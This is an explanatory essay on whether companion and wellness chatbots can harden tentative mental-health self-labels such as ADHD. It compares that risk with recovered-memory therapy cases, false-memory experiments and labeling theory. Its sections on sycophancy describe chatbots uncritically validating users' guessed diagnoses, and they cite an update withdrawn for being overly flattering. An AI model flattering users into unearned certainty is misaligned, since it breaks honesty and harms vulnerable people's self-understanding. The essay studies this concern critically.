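# How Companion and Wellness Chatbots Can Harden Tentative Mental Health Self-Labels

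## Self-labels, chatbots and the concern about combining them

A self-label is a psychiatric term that a person applies to themselves, with or without a clinician's diagnosis, as in "I have ADHD", "I'm autistic" or "this is trauma". Many self-labels begin as tentative, meaning that the person wonders whether the term fits and would still give it up for a better explanation. People have long taken this question to friends, doctors and search engines. Many now take it to a chatbot, a program that converses fluently and often stores what a user has told it for later conversations.

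Some psychiatrists worry about combining self-labels with chatbots. In *The future of psychiatric diagnosis and self-understanding*, Veldmeijer, Frances and van Os (2026) warned that chatbots may validate whatever explanation a user already has in mind, and so nudge the user toward identifying with a diagnosis. On this account, a guess can become a settled belief without anyone having examined the person.

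A hypothetical user changed jobs some months ago and has been distracted ever since. She rereads the same email three times, loses track of the discussion in meetings and leaves tasks half done. One evening she describes all this to a chatbot and asks whether it could be ADHD (attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder). At this point, ADHD is a tentative self-label.

### What a psychiatric diagnosis establishes

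Psychiatric diagnoses seldom identify a cause, unlike a diagnosis of strep throat, which names a bacterium that a laboratory can grow from a swab. Clinicians in the United States, and many elsewhere, use the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which the American Psychiatric Association first published in 1952. A person qualifies for a DSM diagnosis by meeting enough of the criteria listed for it. *Definitions of “Mental Disorder” from DSM-III to DSM-5* gives the DSM-5 definition of a mental disorder as "a clinically significant disturbance in an individual's cognition, emotion regulation, or behavior".

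The manual's authors deliberately left causes out of DSM-III, the 1980 edition. Psychiatrists at the time held several conflicting theories about what causes mental illness and had little data to choose between them, according to an overview in Psychiatric Times (2026). Post-traumatic stress disorder is a partial exception, since its criteria include exposure to a traumatic event.

According to Veldmeijer, Batstra and Van Os, a diagnosis establishes only that someone "is in distress and meets a sufficient number of diagnostic criteria" at a particular time. They are critics of the DSM, and a defender might put it more generously, but the underlying facts are little disputed. Their paper *The DSM needs more than revision* (2026) points out that psychiatry has no robust biomarkers (no blood test or scan that confirms a diagnosis), no clear boundaries between its categories and no reliable way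 to predict from a label how a patient will fare. On biomarkers, they can cite the committee planning the next DSM. The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) describes genetics, brain imaging and blood markers as "beginning to reveal" biological patterns, and those patterns cut across the existing diagnoses.

Reification is the mistake of treating a descriptive diagnosis as a thing that a person has and that explains their difficulties. "I can't concentrate because I have ADHD" sounds like an explanation, but trouble concentrating is a large part of what the term ADHD means. Experts make this mistake too. *The rise of diagnostic identities in society* (Veldmeijer and van Os, 2026) identifies it in a British government review of mental health conditions, ADHD and autism. The review states that a diagnosis "explains" the nature of a condition,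 but some pages later it defines diagnosis by reference to criteria. A diagnosis can still lead to treatment or to adjustments at work, and many people find it a relief.

A clinical diagnosis also differs from a self-label in how someone arrives at it. For an adult to be diagnosed with ADHD under DSM-5, at least five symptoms of inattention, or five of hyperactivity and impulsivity, must have lasted six months or more. Several must have been present before age twelve. They must appear in at least two settings, such as work and home, interfere with the person's life, and not be better explained by another mental disorder. A clinician has to check each of these criteria, sometimes using school reports or a parent's memory.

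The invented user has established only that she is distracted. Her trouble began with a new job, which on its face counts against ADHD, though an earlier, more structured job might have hidden a lifelong difficulty. Poor sleep, anxiety, depression or a badly run office could also explain it. Her guess may be right, but neither she nor the chatbot has enough information to tell yet.

Clinicians also work with uncertainty. For *Expanding boundaries in psychiatry*, Lane (2019) observed diagnostic appointments at several British mental health clinics and described a rising demand for formal diagnoses of conditions with "fuzzy boundaries". Trauma is defined even more loosely in everyday use. In *Interview with Dr Alastair Santhouse*, the psychiatrist called it "something of a self-defined concept" and added that people who adopt that framing can get stuck in it. A good clinic has a procedure for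 checking a guess against the alternatives, and a person whose job is to carry it out.

### Chatbots, wellness apps and medical devices

The chatbots discussed here run on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text how to produce plausible replies. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini handle almost any request. A companion chatbot is one built or used for friendship, romance or ongoing emotional company. A wellness chatbot is offered as help with stress, mood or well-being, but its maker makes no medical claims for it, so the rules for medical devices usually don't apply. The same product can fit more than one category. For example, a general-purpose chatbot is also a companion chatbot for someone who talks to it every night about their marriage.

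The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) reports that millions of people use general-purpose chatbots and wellness apps for unmet mental health needs, partly because of loneliness, cost and a shortage of providers.

In the United States, whether a product counts as a medical device depends largely on its intended use, which is roughly what its maker offers it for. The FDA, the federal agency that regulates drugs and devices, has authorized aids for assessing ADHD and for diagnosing autism. For a meeting of its advisers in November 2025, it also described a hypothetical therapy chatbot that would count as a device. The chatbot would be a prescription treatment for major depressive disorder in adults 22 and over who are not in therapy. At that time the FDA had cleared no mental health tool built on generative AI, according to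 Orrick's *FDA’s Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025). The situation has since begun to change, and Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* mentions that SonderMind, a behavioral health app, is in an FDA pilot program. But the most common use of AI for mental health is still on products the FDA has never reviewed for that purpose, according to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, and the invented user is almost certainly typing her question into one of them.

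Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that it called "overly flattering or agreeable", as the psychiatrists Keshavan, Torous and Yassin recall in *World Psychiatry* (2026). A sycophantic chatbot would tell the invented user that her experience sounds a lot like ADHD and skip the questions about her childhood.

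Chatbot memory is information about a user that software saves from earlier conversations and supplies to the model in later ones. If the invented user asks for help with a work schedule a month later, the reply may take her possible ADHD into account even though she has not mentioned it again.

### The argument of the three opinion pieces

Lars Veldmeijer, who researches mental health care in the Netherlands, and the Dutch psychiatrist Jim van Os published three linked opinion pieces in *PLOS Mental Health* in 2026. Allen Frances, the American psychiatrist who led the DSM-IV task force, co-wrote the third, the only one about AI. The first two explain why a label might change a person.

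*Do we understand the real-world consequences of a future DSM?* (Veldmeijer and van Os, 2026) opens with Veldmeijer's own case. He sought help for stress and anxiety during the isolation of the pandemic. Two weeks after a first online assessment, a clinician raised autism as a possible cause. He was relieved and began to reinterpret his past while still waiting for the formal result. When the clinicians confirmed the diagnosis, he was "almost cheering". For about six months, this new view of himself seemed to help. But he now preferred not to teach, wanted visitors only by appointment, and had to return to his hotel room several times to recharge during a day out in a busy city. He realized that he had not behaved like this before the clinician suggested autism. His anxiety grew, his care became more intensive, and he eventually had the diagnosis removed from his record.

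No chatbot was involved. This is also one man's account of himself, and the effect of the label can't be separated from whatever else was happening to him during the pandemic. Still, it describes a tentative label becoming fixed before anyone had confirmed it, which is the pattern to look for among chatbot users.

In early November, Veldmeijer and van Os described this process in general terms. They call a diagnosis, including a self-diagnosis, a potential "identity intervention" when it changes a person's self-image, expectations and life story in ways that go beyond description and may do harm. The diagnosis brings relief at first, but over time the person may interpret more and more everyday experience through it, until a reminder that it only describes a pattern can feel like a denial of who they are.

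The piece with Frances followed two weeks later and puts a chatbot near the start of this sequence. People in difficulty want an explanation. Chatbots are available at any hour and simulate empathy well, and Veldmeijer and colleagues argue that they also tend to tell people what they want to hear. Someone who suggests that they have a particular condition may get replies that seem personal and "uncritically validate" the suggestion, and may then come to identify with the diagnosis. Veldmeijer and colleagues think young people are especially at risk. They also expect more people to seek scarce professional care for everyday problems because of a self-diagnosis that a chatbot helped them make. In their view, humans should continue to make diagnoses, which should remain tentative, "written in pencil".

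The authors argue from clinical and personal experience and present no data on chatbot users. On the dangers of chatbots, they cite mainly Frances's own earlier articles. In one of these, *Warning*, Frances (2025) acknowledges that his opinions rest "mostly on intuition and experience, not facts". Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues (2026) note in *The Parallel Consultation* that psychologists report seeing patients who used AI to diagnose themselves, but these reports don't show whether the chatbot made anyone surer than before.

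The argument leaves out chatbot memory. Frances had counted recall of past sessions among a chatbot's benefits, and for many purposes it surely is one. But it could also carry a passing guess about a diagnosis into later conversations where nobody is thinking about diagnosis.

Some of Frances's separate warnings about AI and diagnosis concern a different danger, in which the software proposes the label, whereas the invented user already had hers when she came to the chatbot. In a letter to the World Psychiatric Association's journal, he objects to AI as a screening tool because screening produces many false positives and companies will be tempted to set low thresholds to gain users. As a hypothetical example, suppose 50 people in 1,000 have a condition, and a test catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 10 percent of everyone else. It will flag 45 people who have the condition and 95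 who don't, so about two in three positive results will be wrong.

Frances's idea of "career patienthood" is closer to her situation. He thinks social media already encourages people to over-identify with their disorders, and that therapy chatbots will magnify this because people's relationships with them are more intense.

His letter also gives some support to the opposite view. Frances expects AI to be much better than people at describing mental states by degree, whereas the DSM requires a yes or no. If he is right, a chatbot could tell the invented user that attention varies from person to person, and in one person over a year, and ask how she slept. That might lead her to hold the label less firmly.

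### What would count as hardening

The feared change, called hardening here, is a rise in a person's certainty about a self-label, or a fall in their readiness to revise it, without new evidence that would justify the change. Suppose the invented user puts the chance that she has ADHD at 30 percent, and the chatbot replies warmly that it does sound like ADHD. According to probability theory, her new odds should equal her old odds multiplied by the ratio of how likely that reply was if she has ADHD to how likely it was if she doesn't. A chatbot that agrees with everybody would have given the same reply either way, so the ratio is 1 and she should stay at 30 percent. If she ends the evening at 70 percent, her belief has hardened. If the chatbot had instead asked about school, and she had remembered years of lost homework and teachers complaining that she daydreamed, a rise might have been reasonable.

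Researchers could measure certainty by asking users to rate, from 0 to 100, how sure they are that a label fits them, before and after a conversation with a chatbot. They would need a comparison group that read a neutral leaflet instead, since just thinking about the label can change the rating. They would also need to repeat the question over the following weeks, because an increase that fades within days is weak evidence of a settled belief.

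Veldmeijer's case also suggests watching for whether the label spreads to more of the user's life. At first the invented user connects ADHD only with her distraction at work. Two months later she may also blame it for her lateness, her quarrels with her sister and her dislike of parties. This sign alone is ambiguous, because real ADHD also has to show up in more than one part of life.

Contrary evidence gives a clearer test. Suppose she is 70 percent confident that she has ADHD when her mother finds a stack of school reports praising her concentration, and such reports are four times as likely for someone without ADHD as for someone with it. The same rule would lower her confidence to about 37 percent. If it drops only to 65 percent, or she gets angry at the suggestion that she might not have ADHD, she has become less ready to revise her belief.

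Hardening is milder than delusion, a fixed belief that a person keeps despite clear evidence against it. In the World Psychiatric Association's journal, Keshavan, Torous and Yassin propose that sycophantic replies could worsen psychosis in people already at risk, who tend to discount evidence against their beliefs. The mechanism sounds similar, but "I might have ADHD" is an ordinary thought, and for many people it is true. The psychosis cases are also weak evidence about hardening. Kahlon and colleagues caution that "AI-associated psychosis" is a descriptive term, not an established diagnosis, and the evidence for it consists of case reports and media accounts.

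Dependency concerns how much someone uses a chatbot and what that use displaces. In *Chatbot Addiction and Its Impact on Psychiatric Diagnosis* (Psychiatric Times, 2025), Frances describes compulsive use that makes people lose human relationships, though he thinks it is far too early to call it a formal disorder. A lonely person can depend on a chatbot for years without ever discussing a diagnosis, and a label might harden in a single ten-minute exchange, without any dependency. In a nocebo effect, symptoms appear, get worse or get blamed on the wrong thing because a person expects them. Hardening is a change in belief rather than symptoms, though it could cause a nocebo effect.

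Misdiagnosis is the easiest of these to confuse with hardening, because most people would worry first about a wrong label. The invented user may well turn out to have ADHD, but if flattery raised her confidence from 30 to 70 percent, her belief hardened even if it happens to be right. If she doesn't have ADHD but still says "maybe" and books an assessment, she guessed wrong without her belief hardening.

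## How therapists created false beliefs in their patients

In the 1980s and early 1990s, many Americans went to a therapist with depression, anxiety or general unhappiness and came out believing that a parent had sexually abused them and that they had forgotten it for decades. Some also came to believe they had dozens of separate personalities. A number of them later concluded that none of it was true, and sued. This is the closest well-documented precedent for the harm people fear from chatbots, because the false beliefs formed in private conversations with someone who was trying to help. It is also an example of iatrogenic harm, which is harm caused by a treatment or the person giving it.

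*Standards for Informed Consent in Recovered Memory Therapy* (Cannell, Hudson and Pope, 2001) identifies three assumptions behind recovered-memory therapy: that patients may have "repressed" memories of trauma, that they can recover these after years of amnesia, and that exploring them with a therapist will relieve their symptoms. Multiple personality disorder (MPD), now called dissociative identity disorder (DID), is a diagnosis for people who seem to switch between two or more personalities. Its leading advocates believed that childhood abuse, usually forgotten, had split the patient's mind.

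### How a suspicion became a certainty

Patients usually came in with vague distress, and the therapist suggested that childhood sexual abuse might be the cause. Therapists had a decent reason to consider this, because their profession had long ignored such abuse. In Psychotherapy Networker's *How the False Memory Debate Rewrote the Rules of Practice* (2026), the therapist Bill Doherty recalls that "collective regret" about this neglect led his colleagues to start searching for abuse.

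Therapists used very loose criteria when looking for repressed abuse. *The Forgotten Lessons of the Recovered Memory Movement* (Watters, 2022) describes popular books that listed 60 or 70 signs of it, including joint pain, neglected teeth and daydreaming. Ethan Watters is a journalist who co-wrote a book against the movement in 1994, but here he is quoting its own manuals. Many people who were never abused have sore joints or daydream. Because signs like these are about as likely without abuse as with it, they are very weak evidence of abuse, just as a chatbot's agreement is very weak evidence if it agrees with everyone.

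Therapists then tried to bring the memories up, using hypnosis, relaxation exercises, dream interpretation, guided imagery (asking the patient to picture the abuse) and sometimes sodium amytal, a sedative. Michael Yapko, a psychologist who opposed the practice at the time, told Psychotherapy Networker that hypnosis used this way makes recall less accurate and patients more certain, leaving them "very wrong but very sure". A scene often took weeks or months of sessions to appear. When one did, the patient might shake, vomit or faint, and both patient and therapist took the strength of the reaction as proof that the memory was real.

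Patients often doubted the memories they were recovering. Many therapists called this "denial" and treated it as a further sign of abuse. Yapko remembers some who refused to keep working with clients who couldn't "face what happened". *The Courage to Heal*, the movement's best-selling 1988 handbook, told readers that the progression was always "from suspicion to confirmation". Counting both agreement and denial as evidence of abuse breaks a basic rule of probability. If a patient's agreement makes abuse more likely, her denial has to make it less likely, at least a little. A therapist who ignores this will become surer whatever the patient says, and so will a patient who trusts the therapist.

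Watters doubts that the techniques alone could have persuaded so many people to revise their memories of childhood. He attributes much of the change to the survivors' books, talk shows, and celebrities with recovered memories that patients encountered outside therapy. One therapist advised patients who struggled to remember anything to keep reading and watching stories about incest. Relatives were expected to confess or lose contact with the patient, which cut patients off from the people best placed to say that the events had never happened.

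### Burgus v. Braun

Patricia Burgus, a young mother in Des Moines, Iowa, became depressed after the difficult birth of her second son in April 1982. Chicago magazine published the fullest account of what followed in June 1998, based on more than ten hours of interviews with her and on her doctors' sworn depositions. She didn't let the magazine see her medical records, so much of the account relies on her word. Where she and her psychiatrist describe the same events, they agree more than one might expect.

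Burgus first saw a psychiatric social worker in May 1982 and stopped after about a year with little improvement. She returned in February 1984 because of a false pregnancy. She had begun to speak of herself and the baby as "we", and the social worker apparently took this as a sign of multiple personalities. Soon each of Burgus's moods had a name, such as "Super Slow" for indecision. In role-play, the social worker asked how she would sound as an upset little girl. Burgus answered in a child's voice, and the social worker allegedly told her that this was how "Little Patty" had always wanted to talk. None of the six psychiatrists the social worker consulted agreed with the diagnosis. Burgus believed it anyway, because it seemed to explain her mood swings and muddled thinking.

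The magazine's account mentions no hypnosis or sedatives at this stage. An ambiguous remark, an interpretation, names and repetition were apparently enough to give her about 20 personalities before she entered a hospital. This stage resembles a conversation with a chatbot far more than the notorious later part of the case does.

She also began to choose her experts. In 1985 she left the Menninger Clinic in Kansas within 24 hours of arriving, after a doctor told her to get rid of the teddy bears she had brought for her child personalities. Then the social worker gave her a newspaper article about MPD, which she took as "a sign from God". The article led her to Bennett Braun, a Chicago psychiatrist who ran the main conference on the disorder. She was in awe of him and later said, "I figured he must know something."

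Burgus entered Rush–Presbyterian–St. Luke's Medical Center in Chicago in early 1986. By her account, Braun told her that 97 percent of MPD patients had been sexually abused as children, and when she said she had not been, he told her to be prepared to look at it. A consulting psychologist suggested depression and borderline personality instead, but Braun went ahead with hypnosis. He testified that he used it only occasionally and kept no records, but she remembers hours of it every day. On March 27 she started on Halcion, a sleeping drug, and on Inderal, a blood pressure drug, at what she says was ten times the usual dose. On April 3 she began to talk about belonging to a satanic cult.

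Over the next few years she came to believe she had been a high priestess who helped kill and eat 2,000 children a year. She accused her parents of abuse and didn't see them for six years. Her two sons, admitted at ages four and five, each spent about three years in the children's psychiatric ward.

Braun explained away contrary evidence. He had a hamburger from Burgus's family picnic tested for human protein, and none was found. In his deposition he said the negative result didn't settle the question, since the meat might have come from a sample without human remains. When Burgus's husband couldn't see how she would have had time for so many murders, Braun told him that another personality had committed them.

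Her belief weakened after she left the ward in June 1988 and gradually came off the drugs and hypnosis. She calculated that at 2,000 victims a year for 30 years, the cult would have eaten 60,000 people around Des Moines without anyone noticing. She and her husband went back to Iowa to look for traces of the cult and found none. She says Braun told her that no other MPD patient had ever questioned such memories. In September 1992, an article in the same Chicago magazine described the controversy over his work. That month she read her hospital records and saw that the cannibalism had first come up within about a week of the first dose.

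She sued Braun in 1993. The case settled on October 31, 1997, just before the trial, for $10.6 million according to the magazine and $10.75 million according to Psychiatric Times' *Recovered Memory Lawsuit Sparks Litigation* (1999). Nobody admitted wrongdoing. Braun said his insurers had settled over his objections, and he sued them and his own lawyers in 1999. A lawyer for the insurers replied that the evidence was still growing and would have led to a severe verdict. In October 1999 Braun accepted a two-year suspension of his medical license, a $5,000 fine and at least five years of probation, and he promised not to treat patients with DID while on probation.

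Since the case never reached a jury, no court decided what had caused her beliefs. Drugs, confinement and other patients telling similar stories all contributed, and no one can now separate their effects from those of Braun's suggestions.

### What the Ramona jury decided

During therapy, Holly Ramona, a young Californian, came to believe that her father had molested her. He sued, and the Los Angeles Times' *Father Wins Suit in 'False Memory' Case* described the trial, *Ramona v. Isabella*, as the first in which a court had let someone sue a therapist for implanting false memories. On May 13, 1994, the jury found by ten votes to two that a psychiatrist, Holly's therapist and their hospital had been negligent, and awarded her father $500,000.

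The jury concluded that the therapists had "negligently reinforced" false memories, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported a week later, which is a narrower finding than "implanting" them. The foreman said that the jurors were unsure whether Holly Ramona's father had molested her, though they thought her memories were most likely false. The therapists maintained that the memories had come to her while she was fully conscious, and that they had used sodium amytal only to see whether her story stayed the same. Holly Ramona never accepted the verdict and said it had hurt her.

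The jury objected to something close to hardening. Nobody in the courtroom could say for certain what had happened in the patient's childhood, but the jurors thought the therapists were negligent because they had made her surer of an uncertain belief without good evidence.

### Experiments with invented childhood events

Court cases can't show that suggestion alone creates a memory, so Elizabeth Loftus, a psychologist who testified in many of them, tried to show it in an experiment. In *The Formation of False Memories*, Loftus and Pickrell (1995) recruited 24 adults and asked a relative of each for three true stories from the person's early childhood. They added a made-up fourth story in which the participant got lost in a shopping mall at about age five, cried, and was helped by an elderly woman. The relative had confirmed that nothing like this had happened. Participants read all four stories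 in a booklet, wrote down what they remembered of each, and then discussed them in two interviews one to two weeks apart.

Seven of the 24 participants at first claimed to remember at least part of the invented event, and six (25 percent) still did in both interviews. Five of the six rated the clarity of their false memory on a scale from 1 to 10, averaging 2.8 in the first interview and 3.6 in the second, compared with 6.3 for their true memories. When the researchers revealed that one story was false, 19 of the 24 correctly identified it. Loftus and Pickrell claimed only to have shown that false memories like these can be created, and did not estimate how often this happens.

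They suggest that a person first stores the idea of being lost with a sort of tag marking it as someone else's suggestion, and that the tag fades faster than the idea. The idea later mixes with real memories of malls and of being frightened, and the person mistakes the result for their own experience.

In *Lost in the mall again*, Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 123 people in Ireland and published their analysis plan in advance. Coders who read the transcripts found a full or partial false memory in 15 percent of participants at the booklet stage, about 19 percent at the first interview and 35 percent at the second. Repetition seems to have increased false memories, but reports of the true events also rose, from 75 to 87 percent, so some of the increase may reflect what people say when a friendly interviewer keeps pressing them for details.

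The participants judged their own memories more cautiously than the coders did. Only 14 percent said they remembered being lost. Another 52 percent said they didn't remember it but believed it had happened. The second number is more relevant to self-labels, since people can believe they have ADHD without remembering an event. The participants' belief was reasonable, because they thought, wrongly, that a parent had told the researchers the story, and a parent's word is normally good evidence about what happened to a five-year-old.

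*Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, a review by Brewin and Andrews, describes two other experiments that bear on how therapy worked. In the first, researchers told 65 students a made-up story about spilling punch at a wedding. Of those merely asked to think about it, 12 percent came to report some memory of it, compared with 36 percent of those guided through imagining it. This is fairly direct evidence against guided imagery as a way to find the truth. In the second, 15 percent of 20 teenagers and young adults accepted a false story about getting lost in a mall, and none accepted one about receiving an enema. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the general finding that people accept plausible suggestions more readily. Books and talk shows about satanic cults may have mattered so much because they made a wildly implausible suggestion seem ordinary, whereas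 "You may have ADHD" already sounds plausible.

Researchers disagree about how many of these memories are false. *Current state of 'lost in the mall'* (Drouin, Ross and Cornelius, 2025) reviews the dispute. Andrews and Brewin checked the 43 cases that Murphy's team had counted as false memories for six core details of the invented story, such as crying or the elderly woman. Participants mentioned about one and a half of the six on average. About half of the 43 also described a different event that might have happened, such as getting lost somewhere else. Andrews and Brewin conclude that the rate of false memories may be as low as 4 percent. Murphy and Greene replied that the six details were arbitrary and that real memories leave out details too. Loftus and her colleagues added that false memories often borrow from real events, so a real detail doesn't make the whole memory true.

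Both sides have a point, and the rate depends on what one counts. But the low estimate does not change the finding that 52 percent believed the event had happened without remembering it. Neither figure can be applied to therapy, where the suggested events were much worse than getting lost for a few minutes, but the suggestions also came far more often and from someone the patient depended on.

These beliefs can also be undone. The same Irish team tested this in *Unringing the bell* by telling participants exactly how the false story had been put together. Drouin and colleagues report that the explanation worked for the vast majority, though a few people kept believing the story. In one of Loftus's early demonstrations, a woman telephoned both of her divorced parents to check before she gave up the memory.

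### How common it was

For *Reports of Recovered Memories of Abuse in Therapy*, Patihis and Pendergrast surveyed 2,326 American adults online. Nine percent said a therapist had raised the possibility of repressed abuse, and 5 percent said they had recovered memories of abuse in therapy that they hadn't had before. People whose therapists had raised the possibility were 20 times as likely to report recovering such memories. These reports were most common among people who had started therapy in the 1990s.

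The factor of 20 doesn't show that the therapists' remarks caused the memories. A therapist might bring up repression because a patient has already started to recall something, and a patient who recovered a memory is more likely to remember the conversation about it. The survey also couldn't check whether any of the abuse took place. *False Memories and True Memories of Childhood Trauma*, a commentary, questions the inferences drawn from a sample recruited on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and points to studies that followed children with documented maltreatment into adulthood.

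*Recovered memories of abuse among therapy patients* reports an older survey sent to 900 licensed psychologists, of whom 42 percent replied. About 73 percent had met at least one patient who claimed to have recovered a forgotten memory of childhood sexual abuse. Some 21 percent had concluded that at least one such memory was false, and 12 percent had a patient who later decided that a recovered memory was false. But about 50 percent said that at least one patient had found outside confirmation. These are percentages of therapists, not of memories, and the therapists judged for themselves what counted as confirmation. Even so, it would be hard to conclude from these answers that every recovered memory is invented.

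### The dispute over trauma and multiple personalities

Psychologists still disagree about whether people can repress a trauma and later recall it accurately. Most accept the weaker claim that people can avoid thinking about something terrible for years, or can recall a childhood incident as adults and only then understand that it was abuse. Watters explains that memory researchers such as Loftus knew this. Such people may seem to have recovered a memory, and the memory may be true. *Recovered memories of trauma as a special (or not so special) form* grades recovered memories by how valid they are, and ranks memories of events that never happened, usually suggested by someone else, lowest.

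The stronger claim also has defenders. According to Patihis and Pendergrast, who are skeptics, they include Constance Dalenberg, who links trauma to dissociation (a loss of the normal connection between memory, identity and awareness), and Chris Brewin, who co-wrote the critical reanalysis of the mall experiment. Defenders point to experiments in which people told to keep a word out of mind later recalled it less well. Another team failed to replicate this, and forgetting a word on instruction is very different from forgetting years of abuse. Defenders also cite the association between trauma and dissociative symptoms. Skeptics answer that even a strong association doesn't show that anyone stored a trauma, lost access to it and later retrieved it accurately. DSM-5 nevertheless includes dissociative amnesia as a diagnosis.

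The same camps disagree about multiple personalities. On the trauma account, severe early abuse fragments a child's identity, and therapy reveals parts that were already there. On the sociocognitive account, which Nicholas Spanos proposed and Scott Lilienfeld, Steven Lynn and others developed, patients learn to behave like someone with many personalities from books, films, other patients and the therapist's cues, and they get attention and the promise of recovery when they do. They needn't be faking. Burgus's husband watched her voice change at home and came to believe in the personalities himself.

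The case counts support the sociocognitive account of the epidemic. Braun's own figures, as reported in Chicago magazine, are about 200 known cases worldwide from the 17th century to 1970, about 400 in the 1970s, and more than 5,000 between 1980 and 1992. *Sybil*, a best seller about a patient with many personalities, came out in 1973, and in 1984 Braun helped found a professional society that trained thousands of therapists. If clinicians were just getting better at recognizing the disorder, as has happened with other diagnoses, the numbers should have risen across the profession. But one expert on hypnosis was astonished to hear social workers at Braun's conference boast of treating 17 cases at once, while the psychiatrist who led the DSM-IV work on personality disorders said that most of his colleagues rarely or never saw the condition. We would expect a small group of believers to produce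 most of the cases if they were teaching patients the role. This pattern leaves open whether a few people develop the condition without being taught it.

Someone who fully accepts the trauma account can still agree that Braun's methods were bad. In practice, people mainly disagree about whether to worry more about creating false memories or dismissing real ones. A therapist who doubts every memory that surfaces late will sometimes turn away a person who was abused. Similarly, a chatbot or doctor that dismisses every self-label would turn away people who do have ADHD.

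### What the professions changed

Malpractice suits against psychotherapists were rare until the 1990s, according to Cannell and colleagues. By 1998, more than 100 patients had sued over treatment for multiple personality disorder (MPD) alone. Juries in Minnesota awarded two former patients of the same psychiatrist about $2.7 million and $2.5 million, and a Texas jury awarded $5.8 million in 1997.

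Professional bodies issued warnings at about the same time. According to Psychotherapy Networker, the American Psychiatric Association acknowledged in 1993 that true memories are difficult to tell from suggested ones and advised clinicians to be cautious, and the American Psychological Association followed two years later. Cannell and colleagues argued that therapists also had to obtain informed consent by telling patients, before trying to recover any memories, that memory is fallible, that the recovered memories might be false and that no good studies showed the treatment worked. They had served as experts against therapists in several of the lawsuits, as had R. Christopher Barden, a lawyer and psychologist on Burgus's legal team. Barden's *Reforming Mental Health Care* credits the end of recovered-memory treatment with bringing informed consent to the field. Yapko also traces much of today's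 paperwork, and the habit of calling every therapy "empirically supported", to this controversy.

Lilienfeld, a psychologist at Emory University, put recovered-memory techniques on a list of potentially harmful therapies in 2007. He wanted psychologists to agree on what to avoid even where they couldn't agree on what works. He presented the list as "a work in progress", according to the British Psychological Society's *When therapy causes harm*, and the statistical evidence for parts of it has since proved ambiguous. The case that recovered-memory techniques cause harm rests mostly on court records, retractions and laboratory experiments, because it would be unethical to randomly assign patients to be given false memories of incest.

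Belief in repressed memories survived all this. Patihis and Pendergrast cite a 2014 study in which 60 percent of practicing American clinicians agreed at least somewhat that people often repress traumatic memories, compared with 19 percent of clinical psychology researchers. Psychotherapy Networker describes a recent magazine investigation of Castlewood, a treatment center in Missouri. A teenager went there in 2011 with an eating disorder and left accusing her father of years of sexual assault, and other patients reportedly came to believe that they had belonged to satanic cults.

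### Which of these conditions a chatbot shares

Yapko quotes Loftus as saying that memory is most vulnerable when misinformation comes from a credible authority with no apparent motive to deceive, and he thinks this defines a therapist. It also describes a chatbot, at least for a user who trusts it, since it can recite the criteria for ADHD and seems to have nothing to gain from the answer. If the invented user hears "that does sound like ADHD" as the judgment of an informed adviser, it is reasonable for her to go from 30 to 70 percent, even though she has misjudged the source. Believing a story that supposedly came from one's mother is reasonable in much the same way.

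A companion chatbot can easily repeat a label because it is there every night, and one with memory may bring the label up again unprompted. Burgus saw Braun daily, but the Irish participants heard their false story only three times over a few weeks, and an ordinary chatbot user could hear a label more often than that in one evening. Chatbot conversations are also private, but most chatbots keep a transcript, whereas Braun never taped his sessions. A user who wonders where her certainty came from can scroll back and look, much as Burgus found her answer in her hospital records.

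Burgus did have skeptical third parties around her. Six psychiatrists, a consulting psychologist, a doctor at Menninger and her own mother all doubted the diagnosis. Her therapists heard most of their objections and overruled them, and she left or cut off the other skeptics. Someone who talks only to a chatbot may never hear an objection unless she mentions the label to a friend or a doctor, though nobody is keeping her from talking to them.

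Probably the most important difference is that a chatbot has no theory of its own to prove. Braun expected abuse and kept looking for it after his patient denied it. A sycophantic chatbot agrees with the user, so it would tend to strengthen the guess she arrived with, and it might agree just as readily if she came back the next day with doubts. Chatbots would therefore probably harden many different labels in different people, without an epidemic of any single one, and the beliefs would be easier to reverse than Burgus's were. This is an inference from the differences between the two cases, and no one has measured it. A chatbot also can't sedate anyone or lock them in a ward, and it doesn't ordinarily hypnotize people, though researchers have begun to test whether a chatbot's leading questions alone can distort memory.

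Braun's patients could complain to a state regulator, which suspended his license, and the threat of lawsuits made insurers and hospitals wary of anyone who worked as he did. Someone convinced of a diagnosis by a chatbot can complain to the company that made the chatbot, but not to a licensing board, because chatbots have no license to lose.

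## What adopting a diagnostic label does to a person

The invented user risks nothing as extreme as Burgus's belief in murders that never happened. If a chatbot convinces her that she has ADHD, she will have a new explanation for constantly rereading her email, and perhaps a new idea of what sort of person she is. This wouldn't necessarily hurt her, and it might help. Sociologists, psychologists and a philosopher have proposed ways a psychiatric label could change the person who adopts it, and experiments support some parts of these proposals much better than others.

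### Proposed routes from the label to the self

In *Being Mentally Ill* (1966), the American sociologist Thomas Scheff argued that most people occasionally break minor social rules, for example by talking to themselves, and that usually nothing comes of it. Sometimes other people call the behavior mental illness. They then treat the person as a mental patient, reward them for acting like one and make it hard for them to return to an ordinary life. According to this account, known as labeling theory, the label turns a passing oddity into a lasting condition. Critics replied that most people get the label because they are already ill, and that the treatment that follows often helps.

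In 1989, Bruce Link and colleagues proposed a modified labeling theory, without the claim that labels cause mental illness. In their account, people learn early in life how others regard mental patients, for instance that employers avoid hiring them. When someone is later diagnosed, these beliefs apply to them. They may expect rejection, hide the diagnosis or withdraw from friends, and the resulting loss of company, confidence and work leaves them more vulnerable to further illness.

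Scheff and Link wrote about labels that come from other people. In 2025 Ahuvia and Link applied the idea to labels that people give themselves, as Sandra and Inzlicht (2026) explain in *Why Mental Health Awareness Can Harm*. Once someone decides that she has a condition, her general beliefs about it begin to affect how she interprets her symptoms, how much control she thinks she has and whether she expects to get better. The label may therefore discourage the invented user if she already thinks of ADHD as a permanent defect, or get her to a doctor if she thinks of it as common and treatable.

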